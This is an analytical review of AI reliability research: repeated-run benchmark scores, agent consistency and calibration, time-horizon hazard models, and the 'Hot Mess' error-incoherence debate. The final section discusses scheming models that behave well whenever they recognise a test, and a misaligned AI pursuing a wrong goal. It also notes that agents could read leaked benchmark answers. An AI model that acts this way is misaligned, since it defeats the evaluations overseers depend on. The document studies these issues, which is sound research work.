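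| Model | One run correct | At least one of 4 correct | All 4 correct, same prompt | All 16 correct, same family | All 16, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% |
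| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 89.4% | 76.3% | 41.6% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single run, but averaged 85.8% when all 16 runs in a family had to be right. Across all 18 models, the 16-run score ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. Small gaps between models on a single run widened over 16 runs. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one run and 29.4 points behind on 16. Some of that gap came from refusals, which counted as failures and lowered Opus 5.5's score by 4.4 points. With only 136 families, the 95% confidence intervals are wide (about 4 points either side for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6 for Gemini 4 Carbon), so the order of neighbouring models is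 uncertain.

### Failures that repeat

If a model passed each run with a probability of 97% and the runs were independent, it would pass all 16 with a probability of 0.97^16, or 0.61. The top five models averaged 0.86, so their failures must cluster, which could be by prompt or by family. Suppose a model always failed 3% of prompts and always passed the rest. Its 16-run score would be 0.97^4, or 0.89, if the failed prompts were spread at random among the families, and 0.97 if they filled whole families. The observed score is close to 0.89, which suggests that failures cluster on particular prompts and only slightly on families.

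Because of this clustering, the result of one run of a prompt helps predict the next. For the top five models together, the scores imply that after one correct answer, three more runs of the same prompt would all be correct about 99% of the time, compared with 91% if runs were independent. After one wrong answer, three more runs would all be wrong about 69% of the time, compared with about three times in 100,000 if runs were independent. Three retries would therefore fix only about a third of the failures, even if someone can recognise the right answer when it appears.

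The pattern is clearest for GPT-6.2 Astra, which failed 73 of its 3,264 runs. Its scores for "at least one of four" and "all four" are almost the same, so most of those failures must have come from about 11 prompts that it got wrong every time. Weaker models are less consistent. On average across the 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall in the 16-run score to prompts that a model failed on all six runs, and half to prompts on which its answers varied.

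"Humanity's First Exam" nonetheless concludes that leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks, because the top models got at least one of 16 runs right in nearly every family of four prompts. This is a weak test of ability, since a model can pass it by solving one of the four prompts without ever solving the other three.

Knowing that a model fails one prompt helps much less in predicting its behaviour on the others in the family. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on just one prompt, and the model solved the other three on all six runs. Testing only those three would have given no warning about the fourth. Regression tests therefore show only that a model still handles the prompts in the test set, and it may still always fail a user's version of the same question.

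A better predictor is whether other models fail the same prompt. In one family of four spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 failed runs, compared with 11 for the other three combined. Knight and Leveson found the same tendency in separately written programs. A company that checks one model's answer against another's should therefore expect both to be wrong more often than their individual error rates suggest.

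### Mistakes in reading pictures

Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, a disproportionate share even though 58% of the prompts include pictures. The two largest groups were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models tested, assigned these causes. A second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, assigned the same cause in 84% of cases and attributed 72% of the errors to perception.

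Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. Gemini 4 Carbon averaged 29 reasoning tokens per prompt at low effort and 6,616 at high effort. The increase raised its 16-run score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. Across all 18 models, going from low to high effort added an average of 28.5 points on tasks with strict instructions and 1.9 points on counting objects. Gemini 4 Hydrogen's vision score fell from 62.1% to 47.9% with more reasoning, though that comparison covers only 51 families.

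A likely reason is that a model can catch a calculation error while reasoning, but checking later steps does not correct a picture it misread at the start. On text tasks in these tests, longer reasoning usually made the final answers agree more often, even though a longer trace gives two runs more places to diverge. Much of the benefit came from a small amount of reasoning. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% over 16 runs with no reasoning, 36.6% with low effort and 44.7% with high effort.

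How hard a question seems to people is a poor guide to where these failures occur. On the 315 seeds considered for the exam, people were most accurate on vision tasks (84%) and least accurate on mathematical ones (76%), while the models did worst on vision and best on mathematics. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy correlated at −0.64, so models tended to do worse on the categories that people found easier. A developer who tested only the questions that seemed hard would miss many of the failures.

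### How the team chose the questions

The exam's scores do not estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because the team selected questions that models had already got wrong. It kept a seed only if at least one of five earlier models failed it at least once in four runs, and applied a similar rule to the variants, using seven models. The team later dropped one of the four variants in each family. If none had a flaw, it dropped one that models passed especially often, which made the exam even harder.

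The selection also exaggerates progress between generations. GPT-5.5, one of the models used to choose the questions, had a 16-run score of 51.7%, compared with 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Some of that difference arises because the team chose questions partly based on GPT-5.5's mistakes. Comparisons among the 18 newer models are fairer, since 16 of them came out after the team finished collecting questions.

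Some of the variants differ slightly in task as well as wording, although Kelly and colleagues describe them as controlled surface edits. For example, one involves finding the vowels in a phrase and another involves finding the second letter of each word. A low 16-run score therefore reflects some changes of task as well as sensitivity to wording.

Some apparent failures may also come from faulty questions. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, collected 20 answers to each question from each of several models. They flagged questions on which accuracy fell unusually sharply as the models got stronger. These made up 4% to 8% of the questions in MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and 48% to 58% in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A flagged question is worth rechecking but is not necessarily defective.

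The Google team's own audit removed 115 of the 251 families that had passed the human check, for reasons such as ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers and variants that changed the task. When Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed the failures on the final exam, it judged 3% of the wrong answers to be possibly correct. Even a few such errors could matter, because a single faulty prompt that is always marked wrong can lower a model's 16-run score by 0.7 points, and GPT-6.2 Astra was only 7.6 points short of a perfect score.

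People also found the questions harder than the exam's name suggests. Four people tried each seed, with pen and paper but no calculator. Their individual answers were correct 80.3% of the time on all 315 candidate seeds and 90.8% of the time on the 136 that the team kept. The second figure is higher partly because the team kept a seed only if at least three of the four people solved it. All four solved 86 of the kept seeds. The 12 best models each scored above 90.8% on a single run, although their scores also cover the variants.

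Harder questions do not explain the models' inconsistency. When Kelly and colleagues restricted the exam to the 86 families whose seed all four people had solved, the gap between getting at least one run right and getting all 16 right was almost unchanged, at 7 to 81 points depending on the model. The team did not measure how often one person would answer all 16 correctly. Someone with a 90.8% chance of answering each question correctly would do so only 21% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but people's mistakes probably cluster too.

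## The same agent task run five times: the Princeton reliability study

The models tested on Humanity's First Exam answered without tools. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University ran 15 models as agents, five times on each task, to measure how much their behaviour varied. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the models between March 2024 and May 2026, and six of them were reasoning models.

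### What the team measured

The agents worked on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA questions are simple for people but take several steps of web browsing, calculation or reading files. The team used 165 of them, each with one short correct answer. In τ-bench, the agent serves a simulated airline customer and succeeds if the airline's database ends up in the right state. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

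The team set the temperature to zero for all models except the reasoning models, which don't offer that setting. Runs could still differ, for instance because the simulated customer replied differently.

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four dimensions, which they took from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. The first is consistency, or how closely repeated runs of a task resemble each other. If p is the share of runs that succeed, the outcome consistency of that task is (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks:

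- p = 0.5 gives (1 − 1)² = 0
- p = 0.8 gives (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36
- p = 1 gives (2 − 1)² = 1

An agent that fails every time also scores 1. Using only five runs makes agents look somewhat more consistent than they are. An agent that succeeded or failed by coin toss would average 0.2 instead of 0, because five tosses sometimes agree by luck. Consistency also covers the mix of actions an agent takes, their order, and the cost of each run.

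Robustness is an agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. The team tested three kinds of change. In the first test, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reworded each task five times in the style of a hurried user, for example "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" The second simulated timeouts, server errors and other technical faults. The third changed the format of the tools and their data, so that a departure time of 14:00:00 might appear as 2:00 PM.

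In the study, "predictability" has a narrower meaning than usual. After finishing a task, the agent rates its confidence in the result from 0 to 100, and the team compares the ratings with the outcomes. A rating can help a user decide whether to accept a result, but it comes too late to prevent a mistake such as a wrong purchase.

For safety, GPT-4o checks the record of each run for broken rules, such as refunding the wrong amount or skipping an identity check. The score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule on 64% of tasks with an average severity of 0.7, so it scored 0.55. Rabanser and colleagues average the other three dimensions to get the overall reliability score, leaving safety out because an average would hide a rare catastrophe.

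### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores. Averaged over the two benchmarks, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model, has the lowest score on both measures. The table compares it with GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, using figures from the tracker's pages *Claude 3 Haiku*, *Agent: GPT-5.5* and *Benchmark: GAIA*. Haiku was a small model even for its time, which makes the progress in accuracy look larger.

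| | Claude 3 Haiku, GAIA | GPT-5.5, GAIA | Claude 3 Haiku, τ-bench | GPT-5.5, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 12.9% | 62.8% | 20.5% | 79.5% |
| Consistency | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Predictability | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Safety (separate) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.96 |

Most of the improvement in overall reliability comes from predictability, and much of that may just reflect higher accuracy. The predictability score is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that always reported 90% confidence would score 0.35 if it succeeded on 20% of tasks and 0.83 if it succeeded on 80%. On τ-bench, the two models had about those accuracies and scored 0.38 and 0.84. The predictability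 score therefore depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it.

Robustness, however, was already close to its maximum for most agents, so a third of the overall score had little room to rise. How far reliability lags behind accuracy therefore depends partly on how the team built the score, which makes the separate measures more informative.

GPT-5.5 had an outcome consistency of 0.60 on GAIA. With five runs, a task that an agent completes on some runs and fails on others scores either 0.36 or 0.04, so GPT-5.5 must have had mixed results on roughly 42% to 63% of the tasks. The most consistent agents scored 0.84, which means mixed results on 17% to 25% of tasks. Claude 3 Haiku was one of them, because it failed most tasks every time.

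### Actions, rewording and self-assessment

All 15 agents scored higher for choosing a similar mix of actions across runs (0.77 to 0.90) than for taking them in a similar order (0.58 to 0.78). Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents reliably select the same types of action but vary in when they take them. But the order score also falls when one run is longer than another. If an agent searches and then reads in one run, and does so twice in another, the mix is identical but the order score is 0.5. Some of the gap may therefore come from differences in run length. The amount of computation also varied widely between runs of the same task, especially on GAIA.

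Technical faults caused little trouble. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy. But the test may have been easy. It injects faults into 20% of tool calls, and in Rabanser and colleagues' pseudocode, the fault-injecting program then retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail about one time in ten, so a fault would reach the agent on only about 2% of calls.

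Rewording had a larger effect. On GAIA the agents kept between 66% and 100% of their accuracy, while on τ-bench most of the recent models lost little. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline request allows only a few valid actions, however the customer phrases it. On an open-ended question, a slightly different reading can start a different web search, and later steps build on what it finds. Some of the loss may come from faulty rewordings, since Cho and colleagues found that paraphrases sometimes change the meaning. The score also compares only average accuracy, so an agent would still score 1 if rewording turned ten successes into failures and ten failures into successes.

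Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, improved in recent models, most of all in Anthropic's, but every agent remained overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination is the ability to tell successes from failures. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings are useless for finding the failures. The study measures discrimination as the chance that a successful run has a higher confidence rating than a failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. The agents averaged between 0.54 and 0.75, and the most accurate agent had the lowest score. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse.

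Recent models broke far fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund, and severe ones were rare. With so few tasks, even a perfect record would not rule out an occasional violation. If an agent had no violations in all 130 τ-bench runs and the runs were independent, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 2.3% on its violation rate. If the five runs of a task always agreed, there would be only 26 independent trials, and the bound would be about 11%.

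Reasoning models were generally more reliable than the others, though their advantage in reliability was smaller than in accuracy. They did not score much higher for predictability on GAIA or for consistency on τ-bench. Small models were often as consistent as large ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because a larger model has more ways to solve a task. The same explanation would also apply to a reasoning model that tries several approaches.

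### Whether capability will bring reliability

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be measured separately because two agents with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. One may always fail the same tasks, which a company can identify and give to its staff, while the other fails different tasks each time. The researchers accept that an agent capable enough never to fail would also be reliable, but current agents are far from that on realistic tasks.

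The study's scores support the objection more than this reply suggests. For an agent with average accuracy a, outcome consistency cannot be lower than (2a − 1)². This minimum is 0.07 at GPT-5.5's accuracy on GAIA, 0.36 at 80% and 0.92 at 98%, so very high accuracy forces outcomes to be consistent. The four agents with accuracy above 74% had outcome consistency of 0.81 to 0.87, compared with 0.55 to 0.80 for the other eleven. The best models in Humanity's First Exam were also the most consistent. It is reasonable to expect more consistent outcomes as agents improve, but there is less reason to expect them to recognise their own failures.

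The other objection is that consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool should not produce the same ideas every time, and an agent that tries different routes may cope better with an unexpected obstacle. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can drop or reweight any measure that does not suit their purpose. That seems right, but it means there is no single correct ranking of agents. For example, an airline passenger waiting for a refund may not care whether the agent's actions are similar or its costs steady from run to run, yet these two measures make up two-ninths of the overall score.

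The team tested agents on only two benchmarks, with a single agent program for each, and other programs could give different results. GPT-4o's judgements of safety may be unreliable. Running models at temperature zero may overstate the consistency of agents that work best at a higher setting. τ-bench has so few tasks that a single one changes accuracy by almost four percentage points. The newest model tested dates from May 2026, so the results do not cover GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.2.

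Mistakes in a benchmark can also look like unreliability. When the team included the 24 faulty airline tasks, agents appeared more overconfident because the answer key marked some correct, high-confidence results as wrong. On GAIA, an audit before the final version found that agents could read the correct answers in a file on their own system or look them up in online copies of the benchmark, and the team blocked these routes.

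### How errors compound over a long task

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail. If one failed step ruins the whole task, the pass^k formula applies to steps as well as runs. An agent with a 99% success rate at each step would then complete a 100-step task with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. To complete it 99% of the time, the agent would need a success rate of about 99.99% at each step.

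This calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that no failure can be repaired. Agents often break the second assumption by checking their work and trying again. Suppose an agent notices 90% of its failed steps and repeats each of those once, with the usual 99% chance of success. The failure rate per step falls from 1% to about 0.11%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

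The improvement depends almost entirely on noticing the failure. A programming agent can run a test suite, which catches many mistakes however confident the agent is. An agent researching an open question may have only its own judgement, which the discrimination scores suggest is often poor. Repeating a step also helps less if the agent fails for the same reason each time, as models did on many prompts in Humanity's First Exam.

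Errors can also make later errors more likely. An agent that misreads a date early on may then take twenty steps that are each sensible given the wrong date. The simple calculation can therefore be too pessimistic or too optimistic, depending on how often an agent catches its mistakes and how many later steps the missed ones affect.

### Time horizons and the constant-hazard model

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has the most widely used data on how agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. Most of its tasks are in software, and it measures their length by how long a human expert takes. It runs each agent six times per task and fits a curve to the results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time, and its 80% horizon as the shorter length at which the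 curve predicts success 80% of the time. Both horizons are measured in the human expert's time, so they don't show how long an agent can work unattended.

The 50% horizon has grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements using much longer tasks. Models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

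Figures for 80% success are scarcer. METR says the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, but Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* noted in October 2026 that the newest models had no published 80% horizon. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections based on METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google report from their own research work. At 80% success, the projected horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Internal research is messier than METR's self-contained tasks, so a horizon measured on one is weak evidence about the other.

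Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of METR's earlier data. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. Success then falls like the number of surviving atoms in a radioactive sample. If h is the agent's 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

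2^(−t/h)

An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours succeeds on 50% of 12-hour tasks and 25% of 24-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is always 32% of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 1/69 of it.

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a formula that lets the hazard rate change:

2^(−(t/h)^k)

This is Ord's model when k is 1, with a constant hazard rate, but the rate falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the constant rate was probably wrong. The table compares k = 1 with k = 0.6 for an agent with a 12-hour horizon.

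| | Constant hazard | Falling hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 99% horizon | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |
| Success on a 24-hour task | 25% | 35% |

Hamilton suggests that a falling hazard rate reflects error correction, and that people are better at it than models. This is possible, but the data show only whether a run succeeded, not when it went wrong, so the rate comes from comparing short tasks with long ones. The rate would also appear to fall if agents succeeded at some tasks nearly every time and at others almost never, because the long tasks they completed would mostly be ones that suited them. METR's results for GPT-5 show such a pattern. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

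Because task length and difficulty are so closely linked, multiplying a model's time horizon by the same factor does not represent the same gain in ability at every length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks adds error. In a March 2026 analysis, METR estimated that correcting for this uncertainty might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

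METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Extrapolating one from the existing data is unreliable, because Hamilton's formula and METR's own curve fit about equally well, but according to Ord, METR's curve gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long.

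## Whether errors become more random as reasoning lengthens

The Princeton tests showed that an agent can fail some tasks every time and others only on some runs. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of reasoning models' error repeats from run to run, and whether that share changes as the reasoning gets longer. They did the research in an Anthropic fellowship programme and used it to argue about how advanced AI is likely to go wrong. Critics have mostly accepted the measurements and disputed the argument.

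### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Suppose that two models each get 30% of their answers wrong on a 100-question test. Model A fails the same 30 questions in every run, while model B gets each question wrong in 30% of runs. One run of model A is enough to predict which questions it will fail next time, but even after many runs of model B, we can predict only that it has a 30% chance of failing each question.

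Statisticians separate the two patterns with a bias-variance decomposition. Score each run 0 if the answer is right and 1 if it is wrong, so that the target is 0. If a model gets a question wrong in a share q of its runs, its average score on that question is q. The bias is the distance from the target to this average, and the variance is the average squared distance from the average to the individual runs:

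Error = Bias² + Variance

q = q² + q(1 − q)

Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

The table applies these formulas to the two models, averaging over all 100 questions.

| | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, always wrong on the same questions | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0% |
| Model B, wrong on any question in 30% of runs | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 70% |

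With this scoring, the error-incoherence on a single question is 1 − q, which is the success rate. A model that fails a question in 90% of runs has an error-incoherence of 10% on it, and one that fails it in 10% of runs has 90%. The measure describes the makeup of the errors, not their number. All else being equal, it falls as questions get harder.

Multiple-choice questions need a slightly different version of the measure, because wrong answers can also differ from each other. For their main results, Hägele and colleagues asked each model for the probability that each option was correct, and measured the error as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct option. Suppose there are two options, and one run gives the correct one 90% while another gives it 10%. The errors are 0.105 and 2.303, which average 1.204. The two runs average to 50%, and the error at 50% is 0.693,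 which is the bias. The remaining 0.511 is variance, so the error-incoherence is 42%. Using squared differences between probabilities instead gives 39%, and the two versions showed the same trends in the experiments.

The researchers describe a value of 1 as meaning that errors are random. That is a little misleading, since a model that picked one of four options at random would score only 0.5 on the squared version. Its guesses vary, but their average is also far from the right answer.

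### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all current in summer 2025. The tasks included GPQA's science questions and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. In SWE-bench, an agent repairs bugs in real software, and the error is the share of automated tests its code fails. The team also asked the models safety questions on topics such as being disconnected or having their training objectives changed.

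Estimating variance takes many runs, so the team usually collected at least 30 per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten prompts with different worked examples and ran each prompt three times. Some of the variance therefore comes from differences between the examples rather than from random sampling, so a developer who always uses the same prompt should see less variance.

Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions on every task and for all of these models. Harder questions causing more mistakes can't fully explain the rise. On SWE-bench, for example, longer runs also failed more of the tests, which by itself would have lowered error-incoherence.

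Questions that take longer to answer may still differ in other ways, so the team also compared runs on the same question. They split each question's runs at the median length. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half, meaning its errors were less consistent. The team found a similar result on SWE-bench when they split runs by the number of actions.

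Raising the reasoning budget, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger budget gives a model more room to go back and correct mistakes, but they could not show this. They counted how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" in its reasoning traces, a rough sign that it was changing course, and found no clear relation to error-incoherence on GPQA. On MMLU, traces that used the word more often had less consistent errors. The reduction in error-incoherence from a larger budget was also much smaller than the difference in error-incoherence between a model's naturally long and short runs, whose length is hard to predict.

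Model size had no consistent effect on how random the errors were. The team grouped MMLU questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest Qwen3 model they used reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors in every group. As size increased, variance fell faster than bias on the easy questions, so the remaining errors became more consistent, but it fell more slowly than bias on the hardest questions, where errors became less consistent. The pattern was similar on GPQA.

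In a separate experiment, the team trained very small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. The result is only loosely comparable with the others because these networks used greedy decoding, so the variance came from different starting points rather than repeated runs.

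### Errors that reasoning makes more alike

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) appears to report the opposite result. Qwen3 can answer with or without a reasoning trace using the same weights, so Althoubi could switch reasoning on and off without changing anything else. Two sizes of the model answered each question eight times. The table shows the probability that two wrong answers to the same question were identical. AMC is another school mathematics competition, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question.

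| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 38% | 51% | 30% | 49% |
| AIME | 14% | 26% | 10% | 19% |
| AMC | 22% | 25% | 16% | 59% |
| GPQA | 65% | 77% | 61% | 74% |
| MMLU-Pro | 60% | 75% | 59% | 77% |

Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. A model makes fewer errors when it reasons, so the wrong answers with and without reasoning come partly from different questions. When Althoubi kept only the questions that the model got wrong at least twice in each mode, wrong answers still matched more often with reasoning on in all nine comparisons with enough data.

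The two studies are compatible. Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Hägele and colleagues compared longer reasoning with shorter. Their measures also differ. If a model gives the right answer in half its runs and the same wrong answer in the other half, its errors are fully concentrated by Althoubi's measure, but its error-incoherence, the measure Hägele and colleagues used, is 50%. A model could therefore change its answer often but make the same error whenever it is wrong.

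Other evidence suggests that a large share of errors repeat. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), models followed a winding path in a picture and listed the eight colours along it. When two runs both failed on the same picture, they gave the same wrong list 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model. There are so many possible lists that two wrong ones would almost never match by chance.

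*MortarBench* (2026) tested agents on mortgage applications, using two sets of documents for each question. Getting a question wrong with one set made an agent 3 to 10.7 times as likely to get it wrong with the other (6.8 times for GPT-5.5). The paper concludes that the overwhelming majority of errors come from stable false beliefs, but the ratio alone cannot show that. If a model failed the second set on 5% of the questions it had got right on the first, a ratio of 10.7 would mean that about 54% of its first-set errors repeated, which is far more than 5% but not an overwhelming majority.

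The most capable models also have mainly stable errors on easy questions. Kelly and colleagues' results on Humanity's First Exam imply an error-incoherence of roughly 10% for GPT-6.2 Astra, because most of its failures were on prompts it got wrong every time. This fits the finding that larger models become more consistent on easy questions. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of models without reasoning traces, found a similar pattern on factual questions. As models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while errors that appeared in all 15 samples stayed about as common or became slightly more so.

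### Industrial accidents or a steady wrong goal

Hägele and colleagues argue from their results that AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the scenario many safety researchers worry about, in which a very capable AI might steadily pursue a goal its developers did not intend. In their example, an AI running a nuclear power plant gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. According to *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment*, team member Jascha Sohl-Dickstein had proposed in 2023 that risks resembling industrial accidents or misinformation were more likely than a single misaligned AI taking control. The team concludes that researchers should worry relatively more about developers accidentally rewarding the wrong behaviour in training, since that would produce a stable bias.

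RobertM, a user of the forum LessWrong, criticized this reasoning in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. One complaint was that the team originally wrote "incoherence" rather than "error-incoherence". In ordinary English, an incoherent agent cannot pursue anything effectively. But a model with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence of 99.9%, although it almost never fails. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question scores as perfectly coherent.

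Sohl-Dickstein agreed about the broken model but argued that the first model would be in a much better position than a model whose errors are mostly bias. If it pursued a wrong goal, it would not pursue the same one in every run. That is somewhat reassuring if a disaster would require many copies of a model to work towards one goal, but much less so if a single run can do the damage, because the number of bad runs then matters more than whether they resemble each other.

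The measure also compares the results of separate runs, so it does not show what happens within one. Ten runs of an agent could each pursue a single wrong aim from start to finish and still have high error-incoherence if the ten aims differed. A co-author accepted on LessWrong that the term had confused readers, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and said that the team had not studied consistency within a run. The team then changed the term to "error-incoherence" in its paper and revised its blog post, although the abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* on the ICLR website still uses the old term.

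RobertM also objected to the statement that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings", since larger models were equally or more coherent in most of the experiments. Sohl-Dickstein replied that two of the three kinds of evidence showed incoherence rising with intelligence. Those two were the experiment with very small networks and an opinion survey, in which five people ranked 60 AI models, animals, humans and institutions by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence. Neither shows how the errors of large language models change with size, so RobertM has the better case. The revised blog post calls the relationship "inconsistent", which is accurate.

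The more important disagreement is whether any of this applies to far more capable systems. RobertM points out that a model can be biased because it lacks ability rather than because it is inclined towards the wrong thing. Sohl-Dickstein replied that simple measured trends predict far more capable systems better than thought experiments do, because trends in the training error of small models have often held for much larger ones. This is a reasonable argument for extrapolating the effect of reasoning length, which appeared in every task, but not the effect of model size, whose direction depends on the experiment.

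It also leaves RobertM's point about ability unanswered. On a science question, bias usually means a mistaken belief or a gap in knowledge. A wrong goal would rarely affect the answer, so the balance between bias and variance on GPQA shows very little about goals. The safety questions are more relevant to goals, but they measure what a model writes about being disconnected, not what it would do.

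RobertM also objects that the paper ignores deceptive scheming, in which a model behaves well in tests while pursuing another aim. Sohl-Dickstein replies that a schemer would consistently bring about the same unwanted outcome, which counts as bias. But that bias would appear in the measurements only if the model misbehaved during the measured runs. These experiments could not detect a schemer that behaved well whenever it recognised a test.

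One LessWrong reader defended the inference with an argument that the paper does not spell out. If training produced a highly capable planner with the wrong goal, its failures should be consistent, because it would find the best way to reach that goal and take it each time. Mostly inconsistent failures are therefore evidence against such a planner. The logic is sound, but the evidence is weak as long as it comes from tasks where a planner would give the same answers whether its goal was right or wrong.

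### Other explanations for the effect of length

Another critic on LessWrong accepted that longer reasoning and inconsistent errors are correlated but questioned whether one causes the other. For many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long argument can support any of them. Longer runs would then produce more varied answers because of the question, whichever model was reasoning. Comparing long and short runs on the same question does not rule this out, because the long runs could still support more of that question's options.

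This is a good objection to any claim that extra reasoning makes a model less stable, but it matters less for prediction. Whatever the reason, a user who sees a run take much longer than usual can expect another run to be less likely to repeat its mistakes. However, accuracy was about the same in longer and shorter runs, so length is little help in judging whether an answer is right.

A third critic argued that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure that need different remedies. An agent may read an important instruction early and lose track of it after thousands of tokens. It may never look up a fact that a single tool call would have retrieved. Or it may have all the relevant information and still make the wrong choice. The critic predicted that lost instructions cause most of the inconsistency in long runs, and proposed testing this by repeating the instruction just before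 the decision to see whether the failure disappears.

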